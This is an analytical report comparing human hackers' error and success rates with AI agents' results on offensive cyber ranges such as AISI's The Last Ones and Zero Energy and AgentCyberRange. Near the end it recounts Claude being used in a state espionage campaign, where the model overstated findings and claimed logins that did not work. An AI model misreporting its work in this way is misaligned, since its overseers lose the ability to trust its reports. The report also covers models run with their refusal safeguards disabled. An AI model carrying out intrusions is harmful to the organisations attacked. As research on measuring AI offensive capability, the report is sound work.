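Operators can type every command correctly and still make errors of judgement, such as spending an afternoon on a worthless file. Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied such errors in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* by hiding baits in a simulated small-business network of 38 machines and watching whether attackers fell for them. Each bait relied on a known bias, a habit of thought that often leads people to poor decisions. One bait was a note that offered a login that might give quick access and also mentioned a slower, more dependable way in. According to the researchers, people take the risky login because the slower way feels like a loss of time.

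The participants had passed a test of hacking skills, which weeded out about a third of the people who took it. They then spent two eight-hour days trying to get into the network and steal valuable data. Of the 61 who finished, 19 took part in a first round with baits, 20 in a round without baits and 22 in a final round with improved baits. (The paper that accompanies the data, Beltz, Doty and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments*, gives 20 for the final round.)

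The researchers report how many people came across the five most common baits and how many interacted with them. Their percentages imply that the group had 19 people.

| Bait | Met it | Took it up |
|---|---|---|
| Password-protected decoy file | 18 | 10 |
| Note with a quick but risky login | 17 | 12 |
| Commands that led round in a loop | 14 | 8 |
| Accounts with administrators' names but no special rights | 13 | 9 |
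| Files with eye-catching names | 10 | 6 |

Altogether these people took the bait in 45 of 72 encounters, or about 63%. These were not necessarily all mistakes, because someone who finds an account whose name ends in "adm" has good reason to try it. In most networks such accounts do belong to administrators. Beltz and colleagues acknowledge this about such names.

The comparison between the rounds is more informative. People in the baited networks got less far, with a p-value of 0.0495, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If the baits had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about five times in a hundred. The baited groups also sent a smaller share of their commands to the 13 machines on the only route to the targets, and the evidence for this is much stronger (p = 0.003). So the baits quite clearly drew people off course, and probably reduced their progress somewhat.

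Beltz and colleagues also found more alarms in the baited networks, and concluded that people acting on a bias are easier to detect. But according to the data paper, the researchers also expanded the set of alarm rules for the final round, which had baits. More rules tend to produce more alarms whatever the attacker does, so the added rules may explain part of the difference.

The project also built software that estimates an attacker's biases from their behaviour, but its definitions of bias fit badly with what is known about successful intruders. The score for base-rate neglect rises when an attacker abandons an action that has just failed and tries another. The score for confirmation bias rises when the attacker keeps using an action that fails more often than expected. An operator whose login keeps failing can therefore look biased whether they change their approach or repeat it. Yet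 the more successful operators change something after a failure, both in the honeypots and in the Warlock intrusion. The comparison between the rounds does not depend on these scores.

### Strain among the NSA's operators

*Cyber Operations Stress Survey (COSS)* (Dykstra and Paul, 2018) describes a National Security Agency study of its own hackers, in which operators at four sites filled in half of a questionnaire just before an operation and the other half just after it. The study collected 361 questionnaires from 126 operators, and the average operation lasted 5.12 hours. These are some of the best-trained people in any study of this kind. New operators get up to six months of training, and 85% of the agency's operators had at least two years' experience. Some of the work may have been defensive, because the agency's "tactical cyber operations" include authorised tests and hunting for intruders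 in American government networks.

Operators' average fatigue rose from 6.19 to 9.47 on a 20-point scale during an operation, according to the slides for Paul and Dykstra's conference talk, *Understanding Cognitive Stress in Tactical Cyber Operations*. The rise equals 16% of the scale, but it left operators about 53% more tired than when they started. eWeek's *NSA Research Looks at How Stress Impacts Cyber-Security Operations* (2018) reported the 16% as a relative increase, saying that operators were 16% more tired afterwards than before. Average frustration rose from 6.57 to 9.02, which is 12% of the scale and a relative increase of about 37%. Average fatigue after the operation was still a little below the middle of the scale.

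Fatigue and frustration rose about 10% more in operations of over five hours than in shorter ones. Real intruders may work far longer days, as the criminal who installed Huntress' software did.

Dykstra and Paul's survey measured strain but did not count errors. They write that tactical work, like surgery, depends on speed and precision, and that the risk of detection grows with the length of an operation. They also cite research from other fields linking high workload to errors. But in their own data, operators' ratings of their performance, which averaged 14.2 out of 20, were unrelated to how demanding or how long the operation was. Only frustration was linked to lower ratings, and only weakly, accounting for about a tenth of the variation.

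The ratings may not show that experienced operators work just as well when they are tired, even though operators "always pull through with performance", according to the slides. The operators rated themselves, in a workplace that Dykstra and Paul describe as one where failure is not an option, and tired people may be poor judges of their own mistakes. A missed log entry or a server reused by accident might go unnoticed for months.

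The last question on the questionnaire was whether the operator had completed the objective, yes or no. Dykstra and Paul do not publish the answers, which would have been far more useful here. The agency presumably has several hundred of them, from which it could calculate a success rate for state operators at work. But that rate would apply only to single operations of about five hours, and a campaign may need dozens of those.

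### A measure of typing

*Battle Ground* examines operators in the most detail. Its researchers, most of them at the United States Naval Academy, recorded ten volunteers from one university's hacking team for an hour. Eight played a game in two teams of four, each defending its own machines while attacking the other team's. The other two did training exercises. Together the ten entered 2,994 commands.

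The researchers computed keystroke accuracy, which they define as the number of characters in the finished command divided by the number of keys the player pressed to produce it. In their example, a command for logging in to another machine counts as 23 characters and the player pressed 26 keys, for an accuracy of 23/26, or about 88%. Two of the three extra keys were a wrong letter and the backspace that removed it. The third was the Shift key, which the player needed for the @ sign. A perfect typist would have scored 23/24, or about 96%, so the measure counts some correct typing as error.

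The ten players averaged 69.1%. The measure does not track whether a command worked, so this does not mean that about 31% of their commands failed. The login in the example may well have succeeded. If the player had typed it without a slip but addressed it to the wrong machine, it would have scored 96% and failed. Experienced users also often save time by calling up an earlier command with the arrow key and changing a character or two. The researchers did not reconstruct commands entered this way, so players who use this shortcut probably get low scores for it.

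The paper's results conflict. In one passage, Team 2 wins by 3,950 points to 3,146, but in another passage and the results table, Team 1 has the 3,950 points. Team 1 typed less accurately than Team 2 (68.1% against 70.5%), and the discussion follows the version in which Team 1 won. Either way, a single game between two teams is weak evidence.

The researchers also suggest that experienced players type more accurately, but the only player with more than three years' experience has an accuracy of 70.8% in one table and 76.3% in another. The lower figure is below the intermediate group's average, so if it is correct, the pattern disappears.

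In a group of only ten players, eight became more accurate after the first ten minutes of the hour, and eight became less accurate in the last ten minutes. It is unclear whether tiredness caused the decline, but that would fit what the NSA's operators reported about themselves.

### The missing command error rate

A dataset that Švábenský and colleagues released in 2021 is the obvious candidate for counting how many commands fail when people work on a known task. According to *Battle Ground*, it contains 13,446 timestamped commands from 175 participants in security training. Nobody appears to have published a failure rate from it.

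The recording software may be the reason. *Toolset for Collecting Shell Commands and Its Application in Hands-on Cybersecurity Training* describes the same group's software, which saves each command just before it runs but saves neither the output nor the code Linux uses to report success or failure. If the researchers collected the larger dataset with this software, the dataset contains what the trainees typed but not what happened as a result.

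In the smaller set of trainees' commands, 31 of the 240 network scans (13%) were faulty, 17 because the address was wrong and 14 because there was none. In another 13, the trainee had switched off the function that the task required, and in seven the target was a router. If none of these cases overlap, about 21% of the scans went wrong in a way that is visible from the text of the command. Others must have failed for reasons that are not visible there. The figures also come from one tool, which most of the trainees were using for their first task, and some of the trainees were still at school.

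The recordings show that such errors can be fixed quickly. One trainee left out the space between two settings and entered the corrected command seven seconds later. The average trainee's median gap between commands was 15 seconds, so a typical failed command delayed a trainee by well under a minute.

Professionals also spend effort on getting commands to work. *LLMs as Hackers* (2023) compared human testers with AI models on a set of exercises and attributed the humans' high command counts on three of them to attempts to fix errors. It gives no error rate for people. The closest figure is for an AI agent in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025), where 47% of the agent's 244 calls to one common network tool went wrong.

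The GAMBiT data are the most promising source for a human error rate. The best-studied commands come from students, but Beltz and colleagues have released the keystrokes and command histories of about 60 skilled people over two full days each, along with network traffic and alarms. The histories again contain commands without their results, but the traffic would often show whether a command had worked. The data paper does not report an error rate, so someone would have to judge the recorded commands one by one. StealthCup has the clearest outcomes of these experiments but no record of commands, because Kern and colleagues feared that putting recording software on the attackers' machines would discourage people from taking part.

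### Success and noise

Two thirds of the StealthCup teams reached the office objective, and one in 12 completed the whole route unaided. With so few teams these rates are very uncertain, and the 95% range for similar teams is roughly 35% to 90% for the office objective and from below 1% to about 38% for the whole route. A longer contest would probably have raised both figures, and working defences would have lowered them. The rates measure how often skilled people find a way in when there is one, because the organisers had made sure that a route existed, while real networks may have none or several.

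The drop from eight teams to one fits the Triton and Ukrainian relay attacks, which also failed at the industrial equipment, but the reasons may differ. The Triton team had months, while the players had hardly any time left after the office network. Kern and colleagues also say the industrial part took advanced skills.

Skilled people also set off many alarms, for at least two reasons, even when there is a prize for being quiet and a screen shows them each alarm. Team 2 set off the most because it concentrated on finishing and went furthest. In the GAMBiT experiment, the alarms came with less progress, as people tried logins that led nowhere and attacked machines off the route. An intruder who sets off many alarms may therefore be close to the objective or completely lost, and a defender cannot tell which from the number of alarms alone.

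## How often human campaigns succeed

StealthCup's organisers could count every team that started, but nobody can do that for real campaigns. Security companies know about the intrusions they investigate, pollsters survey victims, and researchers collect what governments and companies choose to publish. Their figures look like success rates, but each source leaves out different campaigns and defines success differently.

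### Dwell time and detection

Two security companies publish annual figures for dwell time, the time between an intruder's first access and detection. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for the targeted attacks that the company investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. Mandiant measures that sample in working hours (more than 500,000) rather than cases. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) reports a median of three days across 661 cases that the company handled between November 2024 and October 2025.

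The two companies have different clients, which probably explains most of the gap. In Sophos' sample, 84% of the cases came from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, and 69% came from customers whose networks Sophos was already monitoring. The median for those customers was two days, compared with five for organisations that called in its investigators. Mandiant handles more espionage cases, for which its median was 122 days. The median was the same for cases in which North Koreans had taken remote IT jobs under false identities. Intrusions with a backdoor called Brickstorm, which hides on network equipment that cannot run security software, lasted 393 days on average.

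A short dwell time doesn't mean that the attackers failed. A gang that locks a company's files on the third day and leaves a note has ended its own dwell time on purpose. Mandiant's figures on who first noticed or announced the intrusion show how often this happens:

| Who told the organisation | All investigations | Ransomware only |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff or systems | 52% | 41% |
| An outsider | 34% | 15% |
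| The attackers | 14% | 44% |

The share of intrusions that organisations detected themselves rose from 43% in 2024 to 52% in 2025. But detection that is quick by the usual measure can still come too late. Where Sophos could date a theft of data, it happened about 79 hours after the attack began, and the defenders detected the attack less than two hours later. Attackers also deployed 88% of the ransomware in Sophos' cases outside the victim's working hours.

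These figures still describe human work. Sophos' investigators confirmed only one use of generative AI by an attacker in the period, a fake video sent over social media, and the victim reported it before it caused any harm. Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026* that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. The 2025 numbers are therefore useful as a human baseline, though those in later editions may be less so.

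### Ransomware attacks stopped in time

Extortion has the best statistics because its victims know they were attacked and can say how the attack ended. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,158 IT and security managers in 17 countries between January and March 2026. All worked at organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees that had suffered a ransomware attack in the previous 12 months. Of these attacks, 41% ended before the attackers encrypted anything, 56% ended with encrypted data, and in 2% the attackers demanded money without encrypting files (figures are rounded). The largest organisations stopped 46% of attacks before encryption, and the smallest stopped 34%.

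Encryption is only a means to a payment, so the attackers' own measure of success is stricter. The same survey asked the victims of encryption whether they had paid and got their data back. Multiplying the two shares gives a rough rate of attacks that ended in a sale of the key:

| Survey year | Attacks that encrypted data | Victims of encryption who paid | Attacks that ended in a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
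| 2023 | 76% | 46% | about 35% |
| 2024 | 70% | 56% | about 39% |
| 2025 | 50% | 49% | about 25% |
| 2026 | 56% | 48% | about 27% |

The last column excludes victims who paid only to keep stolen files private. A gang that fails to get paid in three attacks out of four can still make a lot of money, because the median payment in the 2026 survey was $769,000. If each attack had a 27% chance of payment and the attacks were independent, a gang that attacked ten companies would have about a 96% chance of being paid at least once.

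In practice, spotting Bejtlich's single sign of an intruder is often not enough to stop an attack. In the survey, 61% of victims said their firewall had detected the attack before the ransomware ran. Attackers still encrypted data at half of those organisations, compared with 71% of those where the firewall detected nothing. Respondents were relying on memory, and some may have found the warning in the logs only afterwards.

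The 56% is probably too high as a share of all attempts, because the survey counts only attacks that the victims recognised as ransomware. If defenders expel an intruder on the first day, they often can't tell what the intruder wanted. The person who broke into the three companies that Huntress defended in November 2025 never got far enough to reveal their goal.

Attackers may also get more than the survey suggests. At most 18% of the victims surveyed reported data theft, while Sophos' investigators confirmed it in almost half of the ransomware cases they handled. The two shares are not directly comparable, because organisations call in investigators for the worse attacks, but the wide gap suggests that some victims who said they had stopped an attack had already lost files without knowing it. Some of Sophos' cases of data theft without encryption involved ransomware groups whose encryption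 had failed.

### States: getting in and getting their way

The obvious source for a success rate for state campaigns is the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID). The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness began it, and Benjamin Jensen later joined them. It covers publicly known operations between pairs of countries ("dyads") that are long-standing rivals, such as the United States and Russia, and leaves out ordinary crime. One entry can include many attacks. *Expanding the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID)* (Maness, Valeriano and colleagues, 2023) describes 429 incidents between 2000 and 2020, while the dataset's announcement, the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, gives 433.

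Each entry includes the attacker, target, method, objective and severity of an operation. The coders classify 61% of operations as espionage, 28% as disruption, such as defacing or overloading websites, and 10.7% as degradation, which damages or destroys part of the target's networks. They rate severity on a ten-point scale. Few incidents reach five or six, and none goes higher.

The dataset's creators judge effectiveness by how often the target state made a political concession, which is very rare. *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (Valeriano and Jensen, 2019) used an earlier version of the dataset and found that 11 of 272 operations, or 4%, had produced even a temporary concession. Most of the 11 were part of years-long American counterespionage efforts against China or Russia, and all of them came with other kinds of pressure, such as sanctions, negotiations or military threats. In the newer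 version the rate is 2.8%, down from 4.5% in the version before. Both percentages amount to about 12 incidents, so the 167 operations the researchers added seem to have produced few if any new concessions.

This does not mean that 96% of state hackers fail, because most of the entries are espionage, which doesn't aim to force concessions. The concession rate for the 124 operations in the 2019 count that were not espionage was at most about 9%, which assumes that all 11 concessions came from them. Many may have come from espionage.

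Even when a state wants to change another's behaviour, the policy can fail for reasons the operators do not control. According to Valeriano and Jensen, the United States used cyber operations to interfere with North Korean missile tests, but this did not stop North Korea from developing its missiles. In 2022 Iran launched destructive attacks on Albania, which was hosting a conference of an Iranian opposition group. In response, Albania expelled Iran's diplomats and considered asking NATO for help. The operators got into the networks and launched their attacks, although that does not show how much of the planned damage they caused. The political result depended on Albania's government, which might well have refused Iran even if the operators had made no mistakes.

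The concession rate is therefore almost useless as a measure of the hackers' skill. The dataset is an equally poor guide to how often they get in, because Valeriano and Jensen acknowledge that it omits failed attempts to gain access and that for every operation the public learns about there are "surely countless others". It does offer some evidence about the consequences of being caught. Rival states answered 89 of the 272 operations with a cyber operation of their own within a year, and 54 of those responses were minor.

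The other large collection, *A Decade-long Landscape of Advanced Persistent Threats* (Yuldoshkhujaev, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), covers 1,509 technical reports on state-linked and similar groups from 2014 to 2023. The researchers used a language model to extract most of the details but worked out the length of each campaign by hand. Campaigns lasted 137 days on average and ranged from one day to nearly five years. The groups attacked targets in 154 countries, mostly by sending emails with malicious attachments, and their use of previously unknown flaws has declined since 2016.

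The average of 137 days is close to Mandiant's 122 days for espionage, but the two measure different things. Mandiant's figure is the median time intruders spent in an organisation before someone detected them. The 137 days are a mean, which a few very long campaigns can raise, and a "campaign" in a technical report often covers many victims. Still, both figures suggest that these groups can operate for months, evidently without needing exotic methods. Neither figure measures whether the spies found what they were looking for.

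### Speed, intensity and control

In a 2021 article in *International Security*, Maschmeyer argues that so many of these operations disappoint because attackers cannot have speed, intensity and control at once. In his view, hackers use the victim's systems against the victim rather than force of their own, so they depend on machines they don't own, on flaws that somebody may repair and on staying hidden until the end.

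The trade-off follows from that dependence. Learning an unfamiliar system without being noticed takes time, so an attacker in a hurry knows the system less well and has less control over what happens in it. A stronger effect requires either access to more sensitive equipment, which takes longer to get, or software that spreads to many machines by itself, which is hard to control. Improving speed, strength of effect or control therefore tends to worsen the other two. Hurried operations should fail more often, by doing too little, doing something unintended or alerting the victim.

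Maschmeyer tested the argument on five disruptive Russian operations against Ukraine and concluded that the trade-off had limited the value of all five. In June 2017, attackers released NotPetya, a self-spreading program that destroyed data, through the update system of a Ukrainian accounting package. It did enormous damage within hours, but it also reached companies around the world, some of them Russian. The attackers who hit the Kyiv substation in December 2016 made the opposite choice, preparing for months and causing a blackout of about an hour.

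Speed can also come from preparation rather than haste. Sophos' *The song remains the same* (2023) compared 85 attacks that lasted up to five days with 141 longer ones. The fast and slow attackers used nearly the same tools and shared four fifths of their most common techniques, and ransomware was about equally common in both groups. Sophos concluded that many ransomware crews were well practised, partly because the leaked manuals of the Conti gang had taught them a routine. Division of labour also makes attacks faster. Mandiant found that the median time between one group breaking in and a second group taking over the access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. This is because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in.

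The same comparison also gives Maschmeyer some support. Remote-access programs made up 20% of the ten most common tools in the fast attacks, against 40% in the slow ones, and the fast attackers tried to steal data less often. They seem to have given up some control over the network and some stolen data to save time. Sophos's 2026 report suggests, without measuring the effect, that the race against defenders may push attackers into making more noise than they would like.

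Nobody has compared how often fast and slow campaigns reach their objectives, so the claim that rushing causes failure remains untested outside Maschmeyer's five cases. His argument is most convincing for one-off attacks on equipment the attackers have never used, such as the controllers in the Triton case. It is weaker for ransomware, whose operators attack similar Windows networks every week.

### Campaigns missing from the record

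Every figure so far comes from a campaign that someone discovered and, in most cases, wrote about. This biases the figures in at least two opposing ways.

Careful campaigns are less likely to be discovered, so the share of sloppy campaigns is higher among known cases than among all campaigns. Suppose there are 100 campaigns, half of them sloppy, and defenders discover 80% of the sloppy ones and 20% of the careful ones. The public then knows about 40 sloppy campaigns and 10 careful ones, so anyone who studied the known cases would conclude that 80% of campaigns are sloppy, when the true share is 50%. If defenders discovered only 5% of the careful campaigns, the sloppy share of the known cases would be 94%.

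The same effect can lower the apparent success rate. If the careful campaigns reach their objective 80% of the time and the sloppy ones 40%, then 60 of the 100 campaigns succeed (60%), but only 24 of the 50 known ones do (48%).

Failed attempts, on the other hand, often go unreported. A company has no reason to announce that it deleted a malicious email, and hackers who give up after a week may leave nothing to investigate. Suppose that, of the same 60 successes and 40 failures, half of the successes become public but only one failure in ten does. The public record would then contain 30 successes and 4 failures, a success rate of 88%. A true rate of 60% could thus look like 48% or 88%, depending on which campaigns are missing from the record.

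Some datasets leave out failures by design. The University of Maryland's general database of cyber events mainly records those in which the attacker achieved a discernible effect. Its separate collection on critical infrastructure, described in the *SMCI Codebook v1.3.1* (2023), includes only attacks that caused disruption. EuRepoC's codebook (2023) for its European database allows attempts and foiled operations only under certain conditions. These rules make sense for studying the harm that attacks do, but a dataset that includes only attacks with an effect will always show a success rate close to 100%.

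If discovery rates were known, the first distortion would be easy to correct. In the example, dividing the 40 known sloppy campaigns by 0.8 and the 10 careful ones by 0.2 gives 50 of each, which is the true split. Real discovery rates are unknown, and there are only hints that the rate for careful campaigns is low. In 34% of Mandiant's investigations, the victim learned of the intrusion from an outsider, and presumably some victims have nobody to tell them. Organisations often keep their logs for 90 days, while intruders using Brickstorm stayed for 393 days on average. By the time investigators find these intruders, they may no longer be able to tell how they got in or what mistakes they made in the first months. The 14-day median dwell time is also affected, because it leaves out intrusions that nobody has found yet.

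The nicknames, open servers and reused accounts that exposed APT1, Infy and other groups show what mistakes careless teams make and how long those teams can last despite them, but not how common such teams are.

### Success rates by type of goal

Only two of the four goals below have a figure, and neither is a share of all attempts.

| Goal | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Quick extortion | 50–76% | Ransomware attacks, as victims recognised them, that encrypted data |
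| | about 25–39% | The same attacks, if success means selling the key |
| Long espionage | No usable figure | |
| Physical sabotage | No usable figure | |
| Forcing a rival state to give way | 2.8–4.5% | Publicly known operations between rival states, most of them espionage |

The recent surveys suggest that when extortionists got far enough for the victim to recognise ransomware, they encrypted data roughly half the time and were paid roughly a quarter of the time. The success rate per attempted break-in must be lower, but nobody knows by how much. The result was similar in StealthCup, where two thirds of the teams reached the office objective, but these were skilled people who started inside the network, and no one acted on the alarms.

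The evidence on espionage is only indirect, but it suggests that intruders who establish themselves usually get something. In Sophos' cases, thieves needed a little over three days to take data out, while the spies in Mandiant's cases went undetected for a median of 122 days. But spies are more selective than extortionists, so a long stay may mean that they were collecting new documents every week or that they were still looking for the right ones. A ministry that finds an intruder will rarely know which, and has little reason to disclose it if it does.

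The few well-documented sabotage attacks had mixed results. Stuxnet and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid largely worked, while Triton and the 2016 Kyiv attack fell short. Four cases are too few to estimate a success rate. Maness and colleagues class 10.7% of state operations as degradation, but that figure doesn't help because the category also covers damage to data and computers. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many attempts failed, which probably only the attackers know.

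## AI agents in test ranges and real intrusions

A laboratory can run the same AI agent against the same network ten times and count how often it completes the attack, so AI agents have success rates with a known number of attempts. Such rates hardly exist for human hackers, whose campaigns cannot be rerun. The test networks are smaller than most companies' networks and usually have no defenders. Evidence from real intrusions is scarcer, and most of it comes from companies that sell AI models or security software.

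### The 32-step attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a cyber range called The Last Ones, which imitates a company network. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to take over all of it. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that human experts would need 20 hours to complete it.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first to finish. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, so the other seven attempts averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

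The score is the number of steps a model completes before it uses up 100 million tokens, the words and parts of words it reads and writes. AISI told the models whether they had completed the whole attack but gave them no sign of partial progress (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). Even this feedback makes the test easier in one respect, because a model that wrongly believes it has finished finds out and can carry on, while an intruder in a real network may have nobody to correct them.

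The range had no active defenders or defensive software, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. Hardly any error can end a campaign in such a network, because nobody disconnects a machine or changes a password in response. Most of the seven unfinished attempts were probably failures to recover, in which the model got stuck and ran out of tokens before finding another way forward. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access.

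In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version was better. The 95% confidence interval is about 26% to 88% for six successes in ten, and about 7% to 65% for three. Results on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, give some evidence that the newer version was better. The first version never completed that range, and the newer one did in 3 of 10 attempts.

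In Cooling Tower, the first version got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, not at the industrial equipment. Most StealthCup teams got through the office network but stopped before the pump controller. These results are weak evidence of a pattern, because the StealthCup teams were short of time and the Cooling Tower result comes from one model on one range.

By July two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had nearly completed the 32 steps, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The range still had no defenders. AISI also could not tell whether failing models lacked hacking skill or could not keep to a plan through a long attack.

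### A network without planted weaknesses

AISI built a route to the objective into The Last Ones. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* described a harder range with stronger security and no deliberate route. The range imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, and the attacker has to gain administrative control of the research part of the network.

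GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, with an unrelated fault cutting short a twelfth, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in a row are still compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but the change from none to all between successive models is too large to be luck. Sol had nearly completed The Last Ones, a range with planted weaknesses, so its result there was a poor guide to its performance on a range without them.

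Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. By comparison, the NSA's operators worked for about five hours, and their fatigue rose by half during an operation.

Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. Protective software ran on the machines, but no human or AI security team responded to it, and AISI had to leave out one of Windows' protections for technical reasons. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, though they still had no logins. However, the models had no internet access and nobody to help them.

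Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he added that they provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

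Eight of the 12 StealthCup teams reached a similar objective, compared with all 23 completed Astra runs. The comparison is loose because the StealthCup teams had only hours, attacked a different network and were trying to avoid detection. Still, it suggests that the best agents are now at least as reliable as skilled people when nobody responds to alarms.

### AgentCyberRange

In June 2026, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published a test with many more targets and much tighter limits. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gave six AI systems two kinds of task. In the first, the system had to find and exploit flaws in 15 real web applications with 110 known flaws between them. In the second, it had to spread through eight simulated company networks with 156 machines in total, 113 of which were decoys that led nowhere.

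Each system could take up to 150 steps per web application and 500 per network, with a limit of two hours. A step is roughly one action by the agent, so a single step of a campaign can take dozens of agent steps. Each system attempted every target three times. In the table, the "average" columns give the success rate of a typical attempt, and the "any of three" columns count a target as a success if at least one attempt succeeded.

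| AI model | Web flaws, average | Web flaws, any of three | Network targets, average | Network targets, any of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 28.2% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.6% | 26.4% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 12.4% | 20.9% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.2% | 18.2% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 15.5% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 3.0% | 8.2% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

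The network figures are shares of targets, not of completed campaigns. In some networks the best agents took over nearly everything, and in others they never got beyond the entry point. When Liu and colleagues told the agents which weaknesses to look for, GPT-5.5's share of network targets rose from 31.7% to 46.3%. Much of its difficulty was therefore in finding the weaknesses, although it still failed on more than half of the targets with that help.

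Retrying helped GPT-5.5 less than its success rate on single attempts would suggest. It succeeded in 31.7% of attempts, so if every target were equally hard and the attempts were independent, it would have succeeded at least once in three attempts on 68% of the targets. It did so on 43.9%. By the same calculation, it would have found 41% of the web flaws, but it found 28.2%. It must have missed many of the same targets every time, much as the honeypot intruders kept typing a command that the firewall had already blocked.

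Chance still played a large part. GPT-5.5 found 31 web flaws, but 14 of them each turned up in only one attempt. In one network, it tried a ready-made attack on a server and failed, but in another attempt it wrote its own and got in.

Liu and colleagues also looked at why the agents failed. The agents spent many steps on machines with no weakness, whereas an experienced tester would have chosen targets by how promising they looked. They also neglected to search the machines they had already taken over. In one network, an agent that had broken into the company's internal wiki needed to search it for passwords to the next system. None of the six agents succeeded, and neither did a seventh designed for penetration testing.

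Unlike The Last Ones, some of these networks had active defences. Antivirus software deleted suspicious files, and in selected networks another AI agent acted as the defender and responded to noisy scans or repeated failed logins. The attacking agents could often regain access after losing a file, but they repeatedly triggered honeypots and warnings in the logs. Liu and colleagues call stealthy, disciplined operation an open challenge.

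The tight token budget makes these results hard to compare with AISI's. GPT-5.5 used about 37 million tokens per network, compared with up to 100 million in The Last Ones, and AISI found that performance was still rising at 100 million. The researchers also left the models' safeguards on. Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 12 runs, which they excluded from its score.

### Why reliability falls as tasks get longer

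A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people need for it, that a model completes at a given success rate. METR, a research non-profit, measures it for software tasks by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. In its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model released in November 2025, the 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and the 80% horizon only 27 minutes. (METR has since revised its figures.)

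Part of the gap arises because longer tasks give a model more chances to fail. If a model failed at a constant rate per hour of work, its 50% horizon would be about three times its 80% horizon, because a chance of success that is 80% after one stretch of work falls to 64% after two and 51% after three.

For Opus 4.5 the ratio was almost eleven, so there must be another cause as well. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty for a model, which may finish a job that takes a person six hours and fail at one that takes ten minutes. METR's explanation was that Opus 4.5 did unusually well on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. A campaign made up entirely of half-hour steps may therefore still contain one that the agent nearly always fails.

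With these two figures, each doubling of the task's length cuts the odds of success by about a third. Extending the curve to a 99% success rate gives a horizon of about seven seconds. That figure is not credible, which shows that a 50% horizon can establish little about the very high reliability that a long chain of steps may require.

The longest horizons are also uncertain, because METR has too few tasks that long. In May 2026 it estimated that the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and cautioned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

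AISI has the same difficulty with hacking tasks. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, limited to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of task models could complete at that success rate had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview then succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, which take people 8 to 12 hours, so the tests can't show how long a task would have to be before it started to fail. Six tasks are also very few, and AISI had timed people on only some of them, relying on experts' estimates for the rest.

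Mythos Preview succeeded at all of these tasks, yet its newer version failed The Last Ones in four attempts out of ten, with up to 40 times as many tokens. The range is longer by AISI's estimate, but probably not by enough to explain the difference. A plausible explanation is that joining many separate steps is harder for a model than completing one long task on a single system, though the figures can't confirm this.

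### Agents in real intrusions

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people stepped in for only a few decisions per target. The group broke into a small number of the targets.

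Anthropic also reported that Claude "frequently overstated findings" and sometimes made up data. It claimed to have obtained logins that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its findings, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This account comes from the company whose product the group used, and it does not include a count of false reports, so the error rate is unknown. Later models may do better.

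Ordinary criminals have had related trouble with programs written by AI. Huntress' *Reflecting on AI in 2025* describes an intruder at a non-profit organisation who tried to steal passwords from its backup software with a script that failed to run. Another intruder used three scripts in turn:

- The first was supposed to steal accounting logins and send them out, but contained nothing that could send them.
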